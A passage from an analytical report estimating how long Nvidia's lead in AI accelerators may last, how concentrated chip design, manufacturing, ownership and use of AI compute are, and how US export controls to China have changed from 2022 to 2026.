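| SK Hynix, DRAM | 2025 | – | Under 1 | Ordinary DRAM prices rose |
| Intel, manufacturing | By 2011 | 7 | – | The 10-nanometre process failed |
| AMD, server CPUs | 2003 | 3 | Under 14 | Intel produced a better design |
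| Intel, server CPUs | 2006 | 13 | Not yet, after 20 | Cautious customers preserved its share |
| Apple, phone processors | 2013 | 11 (within 6%) | – | Qualcomm bought Nuvia |
| 3dfx, graphics | 1996 | 3 | 4 | Open software standards and a late product |
| Nvidia, graphics | 1999 | 3 | 5 | Nvidia relied on a process that wasn't ready |
| Four graphics leads | 2002 to 2010 | 0.5 to 3 | – | New designs and processes |
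| Nvidia, graphics | 2013 | Not yet, after 13 | Not yet, after 13 | AMD had little money for research |

### Time to performance parity

Fourteen of these leads have a figure for how long a rival took to match them, and the median is five years. But half of the 14 are in graphics cards, where the median is three years. The median is seven years for manufacturing, eight for server CPUs, and 11 each for phones and memory. The median of these five industry medians is eight years.

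Nvidia's lead in accelerators dates from 2017, when tensor cores made its best chip five times as fast as AMD's. AMD passed Nvidia in peak 16-bit speed in 2021, so catching up on that measure took four years, close to the historical median. Parity in practice is harder to reach, because a rival's system must be in volume production and do as much useful training and inference as Nvidia's newest. Google comes closest, but it has only recently begun selling TPUs to other companies.

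By that stricter test, Nvidia's lead has lasted nine years. Five of the 14 earlier leads lasted longer than nine years, continuing for another 2, 2, 4, at least 4, and 23 years, with a median of four.

The formula for closing a lag gives a similar answer. AMD was about a year and a half behind Nvidia in rack design. If its performance grows 20% faster than Nvidia's, it needs 1.5/0.2 = 7.5 years to catch up. If it grows 50% faster, it needs three years. Together, the two methods suggest two to seven years, with four as the best single estimate. Google could catch up first, probably near the short end of that range.

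### Time to lose market share

In memory and early graphics cards, leaders lost first place only one or two years after a rival matched them. But Intel still sells nearly two-thirds of x86 server chips seven years after AMD took the performance lead. If AMD keeps gaining about eight percentage points of market share a year, it will reach half the market in 2028, nine years after taking that lead.

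AMD's gains also give a range of speeds, from about 3.5 percentage points of share a year at first to almost eight recently. Nvidia has about 60% of AI computing capacity, so losing half its share means losing 30 points. At those rates, that would take between 30/8 = 3.8 years and 30/3.5 = 8.6 years, or roughly four to nine years.

Nvidia could lose first place slightly sooner. Google had 22% of new capacity at the end of 2025. If Google gains half the share Nvidia loses, it will overtake Nvidia once Nvidia has lost about 25 percentage points, which would take three to seven years.

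The time rivals take to reach parity overlaps with the time they take to gain market share, so the two shouldn't be added together. Google and Amazon get their own chips at close to cost, which makes a slower chip worth using. Nvidia can therefore lose share before anyone matches its performance.

### How accelerators differ from earlier chips

The main reason to expect faster erosion is that a few customers buy so much. Semiconductor Engineering's *Data center will be >50% of semis* estimated in 2025 that developing custom accelerators costs about $500 million a year, while Nvidia's top customers were each spending $20 billion. At that level of spending, a custom chip pays for itself if it cuts the customer's bill by 2.5%.

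Custom chips are also good enough for the most demanding work. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported in *TPUv7* that the developers of what they considered the two best models at the time, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3, did most of their training and inference on TPUs and Trainium. In March 2026, Meta announced four chips that it planned to release about six months apart, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. But Meta and Microsoft had both worked on accelerators for years with little success, so a large budget alone isn't enough.

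Software lock-in works in the other direction, mostly for smaller customers. Hyperscalers provided 56% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Suppose that Nvidia's share of their purchases halves every three years, while its share among other customers halves every nine, roughly Intel's pace in servers. Nvidia's overall share then halves when

0.56 × 2^(−t/3) + 0.44 × 2^(−t/9) = 0.5,

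which gives t = 4.6 years. The three-year figure is an assumption, but the result is a reasonable central estimate: about five years.

Scarce packaging and memory could add as much as two years to the time rivals need to catch up, because Nvidia has reserved so much capacity through 2028. According to Tiger Brokers, JPMorgan expected TSMC's main advanced packaging process to handle 700,000 wafers for Nvidia in 2026. But the delay could be close to zero for Google, whose suppliers have expanded quickly despite the shortages.

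Fast growth in demand, by contrast, speeds up the erosion. If the capacity the industry sells keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, Nvidia could double the capacity it sells every year and still lose about half its share in three years, since (2/2.5)³ is 0.51. Supply limits and demand growth roughly offset each other, so the range stays at four to nine years.

### AI-assisted chip design

AI could help rivals catch up by speeding up chip design. 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that AI is cutting the usual design time of 18 to 24 months to less than a year. The best example is OpenAI's Jalapeño. OpenAI (2026) says the chip went from initial design to tape-out (when a finished design goes to the factory) in nine months, and that its own models sped up the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hires. They also report OpenAI's claim that AI cut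 the area of the chip's matrix circuits by 10% and its vector circuits by 8%.

Jalapeño performed surprisingly well for a first chip. In SemiAnalysis' inference test, it produced more output per megawatt than any Nvidia, AMD or Google chip SemiAnalysis had been able to test. It also beat the early results that Nvidia and CoreWeave had published for Vera Rubin, and its cost per token was about the same as Vera Rubin's. OpenAI supplied the numbers, although SemiAnalysis watched the test runs. The test used short, single exchanges, which are easier to optimise for than long agent sessions. OpenAI also didn't design Jalapeño for training (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026).

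Jalapeño is also evidence against a long-lasting CUDA advantage. OpenAI started with no software for the chip, and its Codex coding agent wrote fast kernels for models that OpenAI hadn't developed. Shan and colleagues conclude that the protection CUDA gives Nvidia is "potentially dead". That may be true for a company with OpenAI's engineers and models, but few of Nvidia's smaller customers have either.

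Design is only part of the delay, however. OpenAI finished designing Jalapeño in November 2025 but expects to make most of its first chips at the end of 2027, two years later. Nvidia finished designing Vera Rubin a month earlier and was shipping it in volume by autumn 2026. If a newcomer needs 21 months for design and 24 for everything after it, cutting design to 12 months saves only a fifth of the total.

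AI agents can already design small chips with little help. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) gave an agent a 219-word description of a simple processor, and in 12 hours the agent produced a complete layout for one with about the performance of a 2011 Intel Celeron. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported that a new version could handle tasks 80 times larger. In 80 hours, it designed an accelerator for the attention calculation, which is one part of inference.

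That accelerator would cover 5.7 square millimetres on a 16-nanometre process, while an H100 covers 814 on a much denser one. The agent tested it in simulation, and nobody has manufactured it. Verkor, the company behind the system, has an interest in promoting it. Still, an 80-fold increase within months suggests that agents could soon design much larger parts of a chip, and AI models have improved since.

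Verifying a large chip design will probably remain harder than producing the design. A company can't fix a manufactured chip with a software update, and Verkor estimates that a set of masks for a 2-nanometre chip costs over $30 million.

Nvidia can use the same AI design tools. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the main suppliers of chip-design software, all offer AI agents, and most of these run on Nvidia's technology, according to *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026). Synopsys planned to make its seven agents generally available by the end of 2026. Established companies also have more past designs to learn from and reuse. AI-assisted design might therefore bring parity forward by up to nine months, or not at all if Nvidia speeds up equally. Its clearer effect is to let more large customers design their own chips.

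### Three cases

The table applies the lag formula, R = 2^(L/D), to a rival that is 1.5 years behind. The discount is how much cheaper the rival's system must be to match Nvidia's performance per dollar.

| Case | Nvidia's performance ratio | Discount needed | Years to parity | Years until Nvidia loses half its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance keeps doubling every 1.43 years | 2.1 | 52% | 2–7 | 4–9 |
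| Doubling slows to every four years | 1.3 | 23% | 2–7 | 4–6 |
| Doubling slows, but Nvidia alone finds an extra twofold gain | 2.6 | 61% | 5–10 | 7–12 |

If progress slows for everyone, the time to parity stays the same, but rivals' discounts matter more. AMD's 36% discount in 2025 would more than offset a ratio of 1.3, but not one of 2.1. The market share estimate assumes that rivals would then gain five to eight percentage points a year.

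In the third case, a twofold gain equals four years of ordinary progress, so the rival's effective lag rises from 1.5 years to 5.5. The table assumes that rivals need three years to copy the new idea, the time AMD took with tensor cores, and that Nvidia loses no share in the meantime. The second assumption favors Nvidia, since Google and Amazon would still have cheap chips.

The first case becomes less likely towards the end of the decade, because number formats can't get much shorter and each new manufacturing process brings a smaller gain. Nvidia has a good chance of finding the next large gain because it spends so much on research. But Google, OpenAI or a start-up could find it instead, and then Nvidia's lead would end sooner than in any of these cases.

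### How the estimate compares with published forecasts

Analysts forecast chip numbers more often than Nvidia's share of capacity. The table combines JPMorgan's forecasts, reported in *The AI trade could shift back in Nvidia’s favor*, with Fubon Research's, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*. The last column leaves out all other companies.

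| Year | Forecaster | Nvidia GPUs | Google TPUs | Nvidia's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | JPMorgan | 8.9 million | 4.5 million | 66% |
| 2027 | JPMorgan | 9.9 million | 8 million | 55% |
| 2028 | Fubon | 12.4 million | 12–15 million | 45–51% |

These figures imply that Nvidia will lose 8 to 11 percentage points of share a year to Google, at or above the fast end of the range estimated here. But they count chips, and Nvidia's have been more powerful than average, so its share of capacity may fall more slowly. Google may also need Intel's factories to make so many TPUs. Forecasts for 2028 vary widely. Daloopa's *NVIDIA Customer Concentration* gives a projection of more than 35 million TPUs, over twice Fubon's figure.

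Other analysts expect Nvidia to keep its lead. According to Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Highlights Vera Rubin as Key to NVIDIA's Sustained Market Dominance*, Morgan Stanley put Nvidia's share at about 85% in June 2026, saw no significant loss over the previous two years, and considered Vera Rubin the key to keeping it. Semiconductor Engineering also named Nvidia as the likely winner in 2030. TechInsights' *Data Center AI Processor Chips and Accelerators* forecast in early 2025 that GPUs would make up $342 billion, or 75%, of a $457 billion market in 2030. Nvidia's own share would be lower, since that figure includes other companies' GPUs.

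JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Fubon serve investors who trade these companies' shares, and the two American banks also do business with technology companies. Callosum's founder, Akarca, expects Nvidia's share to shrink but gives no figure or date, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia faces smaller AI chip share as alternatives grow, Akarca says* (2026). Callosum sells software that divides work among different companies' chips, so it would benefit if he is right. 이 (2026), in *'AI 제국' 흔들리자… 자체칩 개발 속도 높이는 구글·아마존·MS*, argued that Jensen Huang's resignation would bring a more divided market sooner, but Nvidia reinstated him a week later.

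Forecasts of the whole market have a poor record. In August 2025, Omdia, a market research firm, predicted that sales of AI chips for data centres would reach $286 billion in 2030. By the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue alone, which includes networking equipment, had reached an annual rate of $430 billion. TechInsights predicted $457 billion for 2030, then raised its forecast to over $800 billion less than a year later in *Narrative* (2026).

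### Weaknesses of the estimate

Fourteen leads are too few for a reliable median, and many of them involve the same companies. They are also all famous, and companies that led for a few months and then disappeared are easy to overlook, which makes leads seem longer than they usually are. The choice of markets makes them seem shorter. For example, adding ASML's unchallenged lead in chipmaking machines would raise the median from five years to seven.

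The starting dates are debatable too. Nvidia introduced CUDA about a decade before tensor cores. Counting from CUDA would make its lead about 19 years old, more than twice as long as counting from tensor cores. Only one of the 14 earlier leads, Samsung's in memory, lasted that long before a rival matched it.

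## If Nvidia's lead shrinks, does compute become less concentrated?

A smaller lead for Nvidia would make chip design less concentrated, but it would change little in manufacturing because nearly every designer depends on TSMC. Ownership of AI chips could become more or less concentrated. Google is Nvidia's strongest rival in computing capacity and already owns more AI chips than any other company, so replacing Nvidia GPUs with Google's TPUs can increase the largest owner's share of the world's capacity.

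### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal companies score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, as Akimitsu explains.

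In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 65.6% of new AI computing capacity, Google 21.6%, AMD 5.0%, Amazon 4.9% and Huawei 2.9%, based on Voronoi's figures. The index for chip design was therefore

65.6² + 21.6² + 5.0² + 4.9² + 2.9² ≈ 4,820,

equivalent to about two equal-sized designers. Nvidia alone contributes 4,300 points. If its share halves, the result depends on who gains the other half.

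| Who gains half of Nvidia's share | Index for chip design |
|---|---|
| Google alone | 4,090 |
| Google gains half of it; AMD, Amazon and Huawei split the rest | 2,810 |
| Ten new designers, equally | 1,710 |

If Google gained everything Nvidia lost, the market would be almost as concentrated as before, with a different leader.

The next table compares design with other parts of the supply chain, and with the ownership and use of the finished chips. Akimitsu calculated the figures for design tools, cloud services, memory, packaging and lithography. The others are calculated here from market shares, and the last two are rough estimates.

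| What companies control | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Foundry revenue, all processes | TSMC, 72.5% | 5,350 |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, 66% | 4,820 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three makers, 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip-design software | Three companies, 74% together | 2,030 |
| Cloud services | Three companies, 63% together | 1,410 |
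| Ownership of AI chips | Google, 25% | about 1,200 |
| Use of AI chips | OpenAI, 11% | at least 300 |

Markets further up the supply chain from the user are mostly more concentrated. A change of leader also doesn't necessarily make a market less concentrated. Samsung may overtake SK Hynix in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), for example, but the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index can't fall below 3,333 while only three companies make HBM.

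Chip design is much more concentrated by country than by company. Four of the five designers are American, and together they shipped 97% of new capacity, so the index for design by country is about 9,430. That index would stay the same if Google took half of Nvidia's share. Akimitsu finds a similar contrast among the developers of leading AI models, with an index of about 490 by company in 2025 and about 5,500 by country in the first seven months of 2026.

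A high index doesn't show how much harm a supplier could do, which depends partly on the input's share of the product's cost. If an input makes up 2% of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by only 2%, but without the input nobody can make the chip. Akimitsu therefore argues that losing a concentrated input is a greater danger than paying more for it. His main example is gallium, a metal used in some chips. China produces about 99% of it and banned exports to the United States in 2024. HBM carries both risks because it is also the most expensive part of an accelerator.

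### Why TSMC and ASML are harder to catch than Nvidia

TSMC's lead in chip manufacturing has grown while rivals have been narrowing Nvidia's lead in accelerators. TSMC's share of foundry revenue rose from 53.1% in the third quarter of 2021 (Jeong, *The 3Q Foundry Market Grew by 12%... TSMC-Samsung Gap Slightly Widened*) to 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (TrendForce, *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26*, 2026). Both figures include older processes, where TSMC has more competition. ASML has been the only supplier of EUV machines since chipmakers began using them in volume production in 2019.

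One reason is that process knowledge is hard to copy. A chip designer can study a rival's finished chip, adopt public number formats and start again with the next generation. A foundry has to tune hundreds of manufacturing steps to each other, which it learns to do mostly by running wafers and finding out what went wrong. It can't work out the right settings from a rival's finished chip or from the machines it buys.

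Yields show how much this knowledge is worth. *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit* (LaPedus, 2026) reports mid-2026 estimates by an analyst at the investment bank KeyBanc, who put yields at 90% for TSMC's 2-nanometre process, 85% for Intel's 18A and 50% to 60% for Samsung's 2-nanometre process. TSMC charges about $30,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer, according to *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单* (鲍). At a 60% yield, Samsung would have to charge $20,000 per wafer to match TSMC's price per working chip.

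Samsung's disadvantage is greater for accelerators because their dies are so large. If the 90% and 60% yields apply to a small phone chip and defects occur at random, a die four times as large would have a yield of 0.9⁴ = 66% at TSMC and 0.6⁴ = 13% at Samsung. Samsung would then have to cut its wafer price to about $6,000. The real gap is smaller because designers can switch off faulty parts of a large chip and sell the rest, but a large accelerator die is still one of the hardest products to move away from TSMC.

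Supplier networks also protect both companies. ASML's machines create EUV light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin, about 50,000 times a second. Trumpf makes the lasers, and Zeiss makes the mirrors that direct the light. Both are German companies that spent years developing these parts with ASML. A rival would need equally good suppliers as well as its own machine. Nikon and Canon, the other established makers of lithography machines, both gave up on EUV. ASML's customers Intel, Samsung and TSMC also bought shares in it in 2012 and helped pay for its research.

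TSMC's network includes the design-software companies, which adapt their tools to its processes. A chip laid out for TSMC needs a new layout before another foundry can make it. For example, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reports that Samsung had to complete its own version of the AI5, a Tesla chip for self-driving cars.

Entering chip manufacturing also costs far more than entering chip design. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* describes manufacturing as an oligopoly protected by the price of new factories and by expertise that is hard to reproduce. LaPedus calculates that Intel's foundry business lost $28 billion between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2026. That is about $11 billion a year, over 20 times the estimated $500 million a year for developing a custom accelerator. A new designer can pay TSMC to make its chips, while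 a new foundry has to build a factory and find enough customers to fill it.

Intel's history shows that a manufacturing lead can disappear, and TSMC has already lost its lead by one measure, time to market. Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre-class chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, while TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) forecast the first product with a TSMC 2-nanometre chip no earlier than the third quarter. TSMC's remaining advantages are its yields, capacity and customers' trust.

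### Intel and Samsung as alternative foundries

TSMC cannot meet demand, which gives Samsung and Intel an opening. TrendForce reports that TSMC's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre production lines were full by the second quarter of 2026. *TSMC 3nm lead times surpass one year as Samsung faces Intel* (Tsai, 2026) puts the wait for 3-nanometre chips at over a year. Industry sources quoted by 鲍 believe that TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity is already booked until 2028.

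Intel has good yields but few outside customers. In November 2026 its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first external customer for 18A. He did not name the company, and the Japanese designer Socionext had already said in August that it would use the same version of the process (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). Outside customers paid Intel's foundry business $293 million in the second quarter, 5% of its sales and about 0.5% of all foundries' revenue. The foundry business lost another $1.9 billion in the third quarter (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*). Intel named no new high-volume customer for its next process, 14A, in its results for that quarter (Blackwood, 2026, *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*).

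Intel is doing better in packaging. LaPedus reports that it has won packaging work from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) describes an expanded deal with Microsoft in November. Packaging is therefore the part of TSMC's business most likely to become less concentrated soon. If TSMC's share fell from 90% to 70% and Intel's rose to 20%, the index would drop from 8,100 to about 5,300. One obstacle is a shortage of substrates, because only 60% to 70% of those made for Intel's packages work.

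Samsung, by contrast, has many possible customers but poor yields. TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026) lists Google, Nvidia, Tesla, AMD and BYD as companies that have placed orders or are negotiating. 鲍 reports that Samsung's 2-nanometre yield doubled from about 30% in mid-2025 to nearly 60% in September 2026. Its share of foundry revenue was only 5.9% in the second quarter, barely ahead of the Chinese foundry SMIC at 5.4%.

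Amazon and Google are considering Samsung as a chip manufacturer because TSMC is short of 2-nanometre capacity, according to *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026). But much of this work would not be for the main part of an accelerator. *Samsung pode fabricar CPUs de 2 nm para Amazon e Google* (TecStudio, 2026) describes the orders as server CPUs, with large volumes only from 2028. *Samsung weighs outsourcing Google TPU back-end design as 2nm demand grows* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung is also working on a die for a future TPU, but that die handles input and output.

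The most important exception would be Anthropic's planned AI chip, which Samsung will reportedly make (Zafar 2026, *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer*). Neither this order nor a possible one from Broadcom is certain. *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang 2026) argues that Samsung's recovery depends on good yields and steady output at its new factory in Texas. Samsung aims to turn its foundry business around in 2028, so TSMC will probably still make most accelerators at the end of the decade, whoever designs them.

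### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The table gives each company's holdings in H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million sold. The figures for Google and Meta come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The others are Epoch AI estimates reported in an article on longform.social.

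| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 12% |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | 5.8 million | 29% |

TPUs provide almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents. The other four companies' capacity comes mostly from Nvidia chips. Epoch AI leaves out the chips Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, but says the two companies produce far fewer than Google and Amazon do.

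The ownership index is only about 1,200, since no company has more than a quarter of the total. But all five companies are American and together they own 71%, so an index by country would be at least 71² ≈ 5,000. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. Ownership doesn't show where the chips are, because American companies build data centres around the world. About half of all data-centre capacity, including capacity for ordinary computing, is in the United States, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*.

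### Who uses them

Some of the largest users own hardly any chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading AI developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% confidence interval | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
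| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own data centres |

Google owned about three times as much computing capacity as OpenAI used, but its AI developer, Google DeepMind, may have had less capacity than OpenAI. About half of Google's capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's models. Google also needs chips for services such as recommendations, and Meta uses many of its GPUs to choose the posts and ads people see on its apps.

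Delays in installing chips also widen the gap between owning chips and using them. If installation takes three months, roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, and the five developers used 6.1 million of them, or 38%. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were in operation, and the five used about half.

Use is therefore more dispersed than ownership, but this may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the capacity in operation. In an illustrative scenario from Epoch AI, they start at 20% and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. If each then had 40%, the index for use would be at least 3,200. The scenario requires the two companies' revenue to keep growing extremely fast, but it shows that use could become highly concentrated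 even if many companies designed and owned the chips.

A developer that rents compute depends on the owner, though it can reduce the risk by renting from several. In 2026, Anthropic added CoreWeave as a supplier and agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The xAI deal, which also includes part of a second data centre, costs Anthropic up to $15 billion a year. xAI develops competing models, so owners are evidently willing to rent to rivals when the price is high enough.

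### Do custom chips spread control of compute?

Custom chips weaken Nvidia, but they don't necessarily spread computing capacity among more owners. According to Epoch AI, hyperscalers accounted for about half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips between 2023 and 2025, and smaller clouds, AI developers and other buyers accounted for the rest. Google, by contrast, kept nearly all of its TPUs. TPUs and Trainium chips also need the same advanced manufacturing, HBM and packaging as Nvidia's GPUs, so while supplies are short, an extra TPU can mean one fewer GPU for a smaller buyer.

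Chip design can become less concentrated while ownership becomes more concentrated. In the second case in the table of design shares, Google's share of new capacity rises to 38% and the design index falls from 4,820 to 2,810. If Google kept all of its TPUs and bought no other chips, and the other owners divided the rest in their present proportions, several years of this would raise the ownership index from about 1,200 to about 1,900.

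If Google instead sold half of its TPUs to those other owners, the ownership index would fall to about 1,100. Ownership becomes less concentrated only if Google sells more than about a third of its TPUs. Renting them out through Google's cloud spreads their use but doesn't lower the index, because Google still owns them and can decide whether to renew the contract.

There is no good public figure for the share of TPUs that Google now sells, so it isn't yet clear which side of the break-even point Google is on. Epoch AI names Anthropic as a 2026 buyer. Sales to Anthropic move chips from the largest owner to one of the largest users, which spreads control less than sales to many small companies would.

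There is a stronger case that custom chips have spread the use of compute among more AI developers. At the end of 2025, Amazon's largest data centre for Anthropic held Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, over 40% of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total computing capacity. Without Trainium and TPUs, Anthropic would have had to compete with OpenAI and others for Nvidia's GPUs, and might be much smaller.

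Competition could also make chips cheaper. At the B300's price of about $17,000 per H100-equivalent, the chips for a cluster equal to 10,000 H100s cost about $170 million. If the price halved, more companies and universities could afford a cluster that size. Shares of total compute might not change, though, since the hyperscalers could also buy twice as much. And a lower price wouldn't increase the number of chips made while factories are already at full capacity.

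New cloud companies may do more to spread ownership, and most of them rely on Nvidia. Hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell from 69% to 56% in the year to October 2026. If designers' shares of new capacity stayed as they were in the last quarter of 2025, Google and Amazon kept all their own chips, and hyperscalers bought half of AMD's, then hyperscalers' share of all new capacity fell from about 74% to 66%. This estimate is crude, partly because Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment, but it suggests that hyperscalers' 71% share of ownership may have stopped rising in 2026. If so, it stopped because Nvidia sold more to everyone else, and a rapid shift from Nvidia's GPUs to TPUs that Google keeps would tend to raise hyperscalers' share again.

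## Do export controls preserve a hardware lead or shorten it?

US export controls have so far lengthened China's lag in AI accelerators. In 2019, when TSMC still manufactured for Huawei, Huawei's best accelerator was faster on paper than Nvidia's. Huawei now does not expect to match the peak speed of Nvidia's 2022 chip until 2027. But the controls have also left Chinese designers a large home market with little foreign competition, which could help them catch up later. The outcome probably depends more on whether China can make its own chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than on the limits on finished chips.

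### What the rules restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence mainly by their Total Processing Performance (TPP), or peak speed times the number of bits. It also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a company could sell several small, fast chips in place of one large one. In the rules that Del Sozzo and colleagues summarise, a data-centre chip needs a licence for China if it meets any of these conditions:

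- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a density of 19. At that density, a chip a tenth of its size would reach the 1,600 limit. Nvidia designed a slower version for China, the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9, just inside the limits.

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States extend its export controls to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses such technology, so the United States could stop TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei.

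Separate rules restrict what China would need to make its own accelerators. BIS restricts HBM that transfers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of package area. Del Sozzo and colleagues think this generally still allows HBM2, a standard from about 2016, but no later version. The United States also restricts tools for making advanced chips, and Japan and the Netherlands have adopted similar limits. ASML has never been able to ship an EUV lithography machine to China.

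### The rules from 2022 to 2026

| Date | Main change | Best Nvidia accelerator China could buy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on TPP combined with connection speed, and on chipmaking tools | H800, an H100 with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Performance density replaces connection speed | H20 |
| December 2024 | Limits on HBM and more tools | H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for faster chips | H200 |
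| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips in other countries | H200, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it |

The table leaves out a few months in 2025 when the United States blocked the H20 too. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the details in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now considers applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, instead of presuming it will refuse them.

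The exporter has to show that the sale won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips. Shipments of a model to China also can't exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers. For the H200, that cap will stop rising once Americans stop buying the chip.

BIS approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for sale to China between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies applied to ship, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. Each chip has at least the computing power of one H100. Delivering all of them would have nearly doubled the computing capacity that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

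In July, a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200s had reached China despite US approvals (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Reuters later found that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. China may be partly responsible for the low volume, since its regulators had discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025.

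Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that shipping advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad already required a licence, and had since before 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). This requirement did not cover renting chips in a foreign data centre. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) announced a rule to close that gap, and the rule took effect on 19 November.

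Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide companies based in China with more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 760 H200s, or three of Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which would exceed the limit by a factor of 2.7. Linked data centres count as one, so a cloud company can't avoid the limit by dividing the work between them.

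The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It also abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the Trump administration never enforced. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) notes a possible exemption for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products.

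Congress may soon write some of these limits into law. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 5 December. The package includes three chip bills:

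- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Senate version of the defence bill has included it since July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
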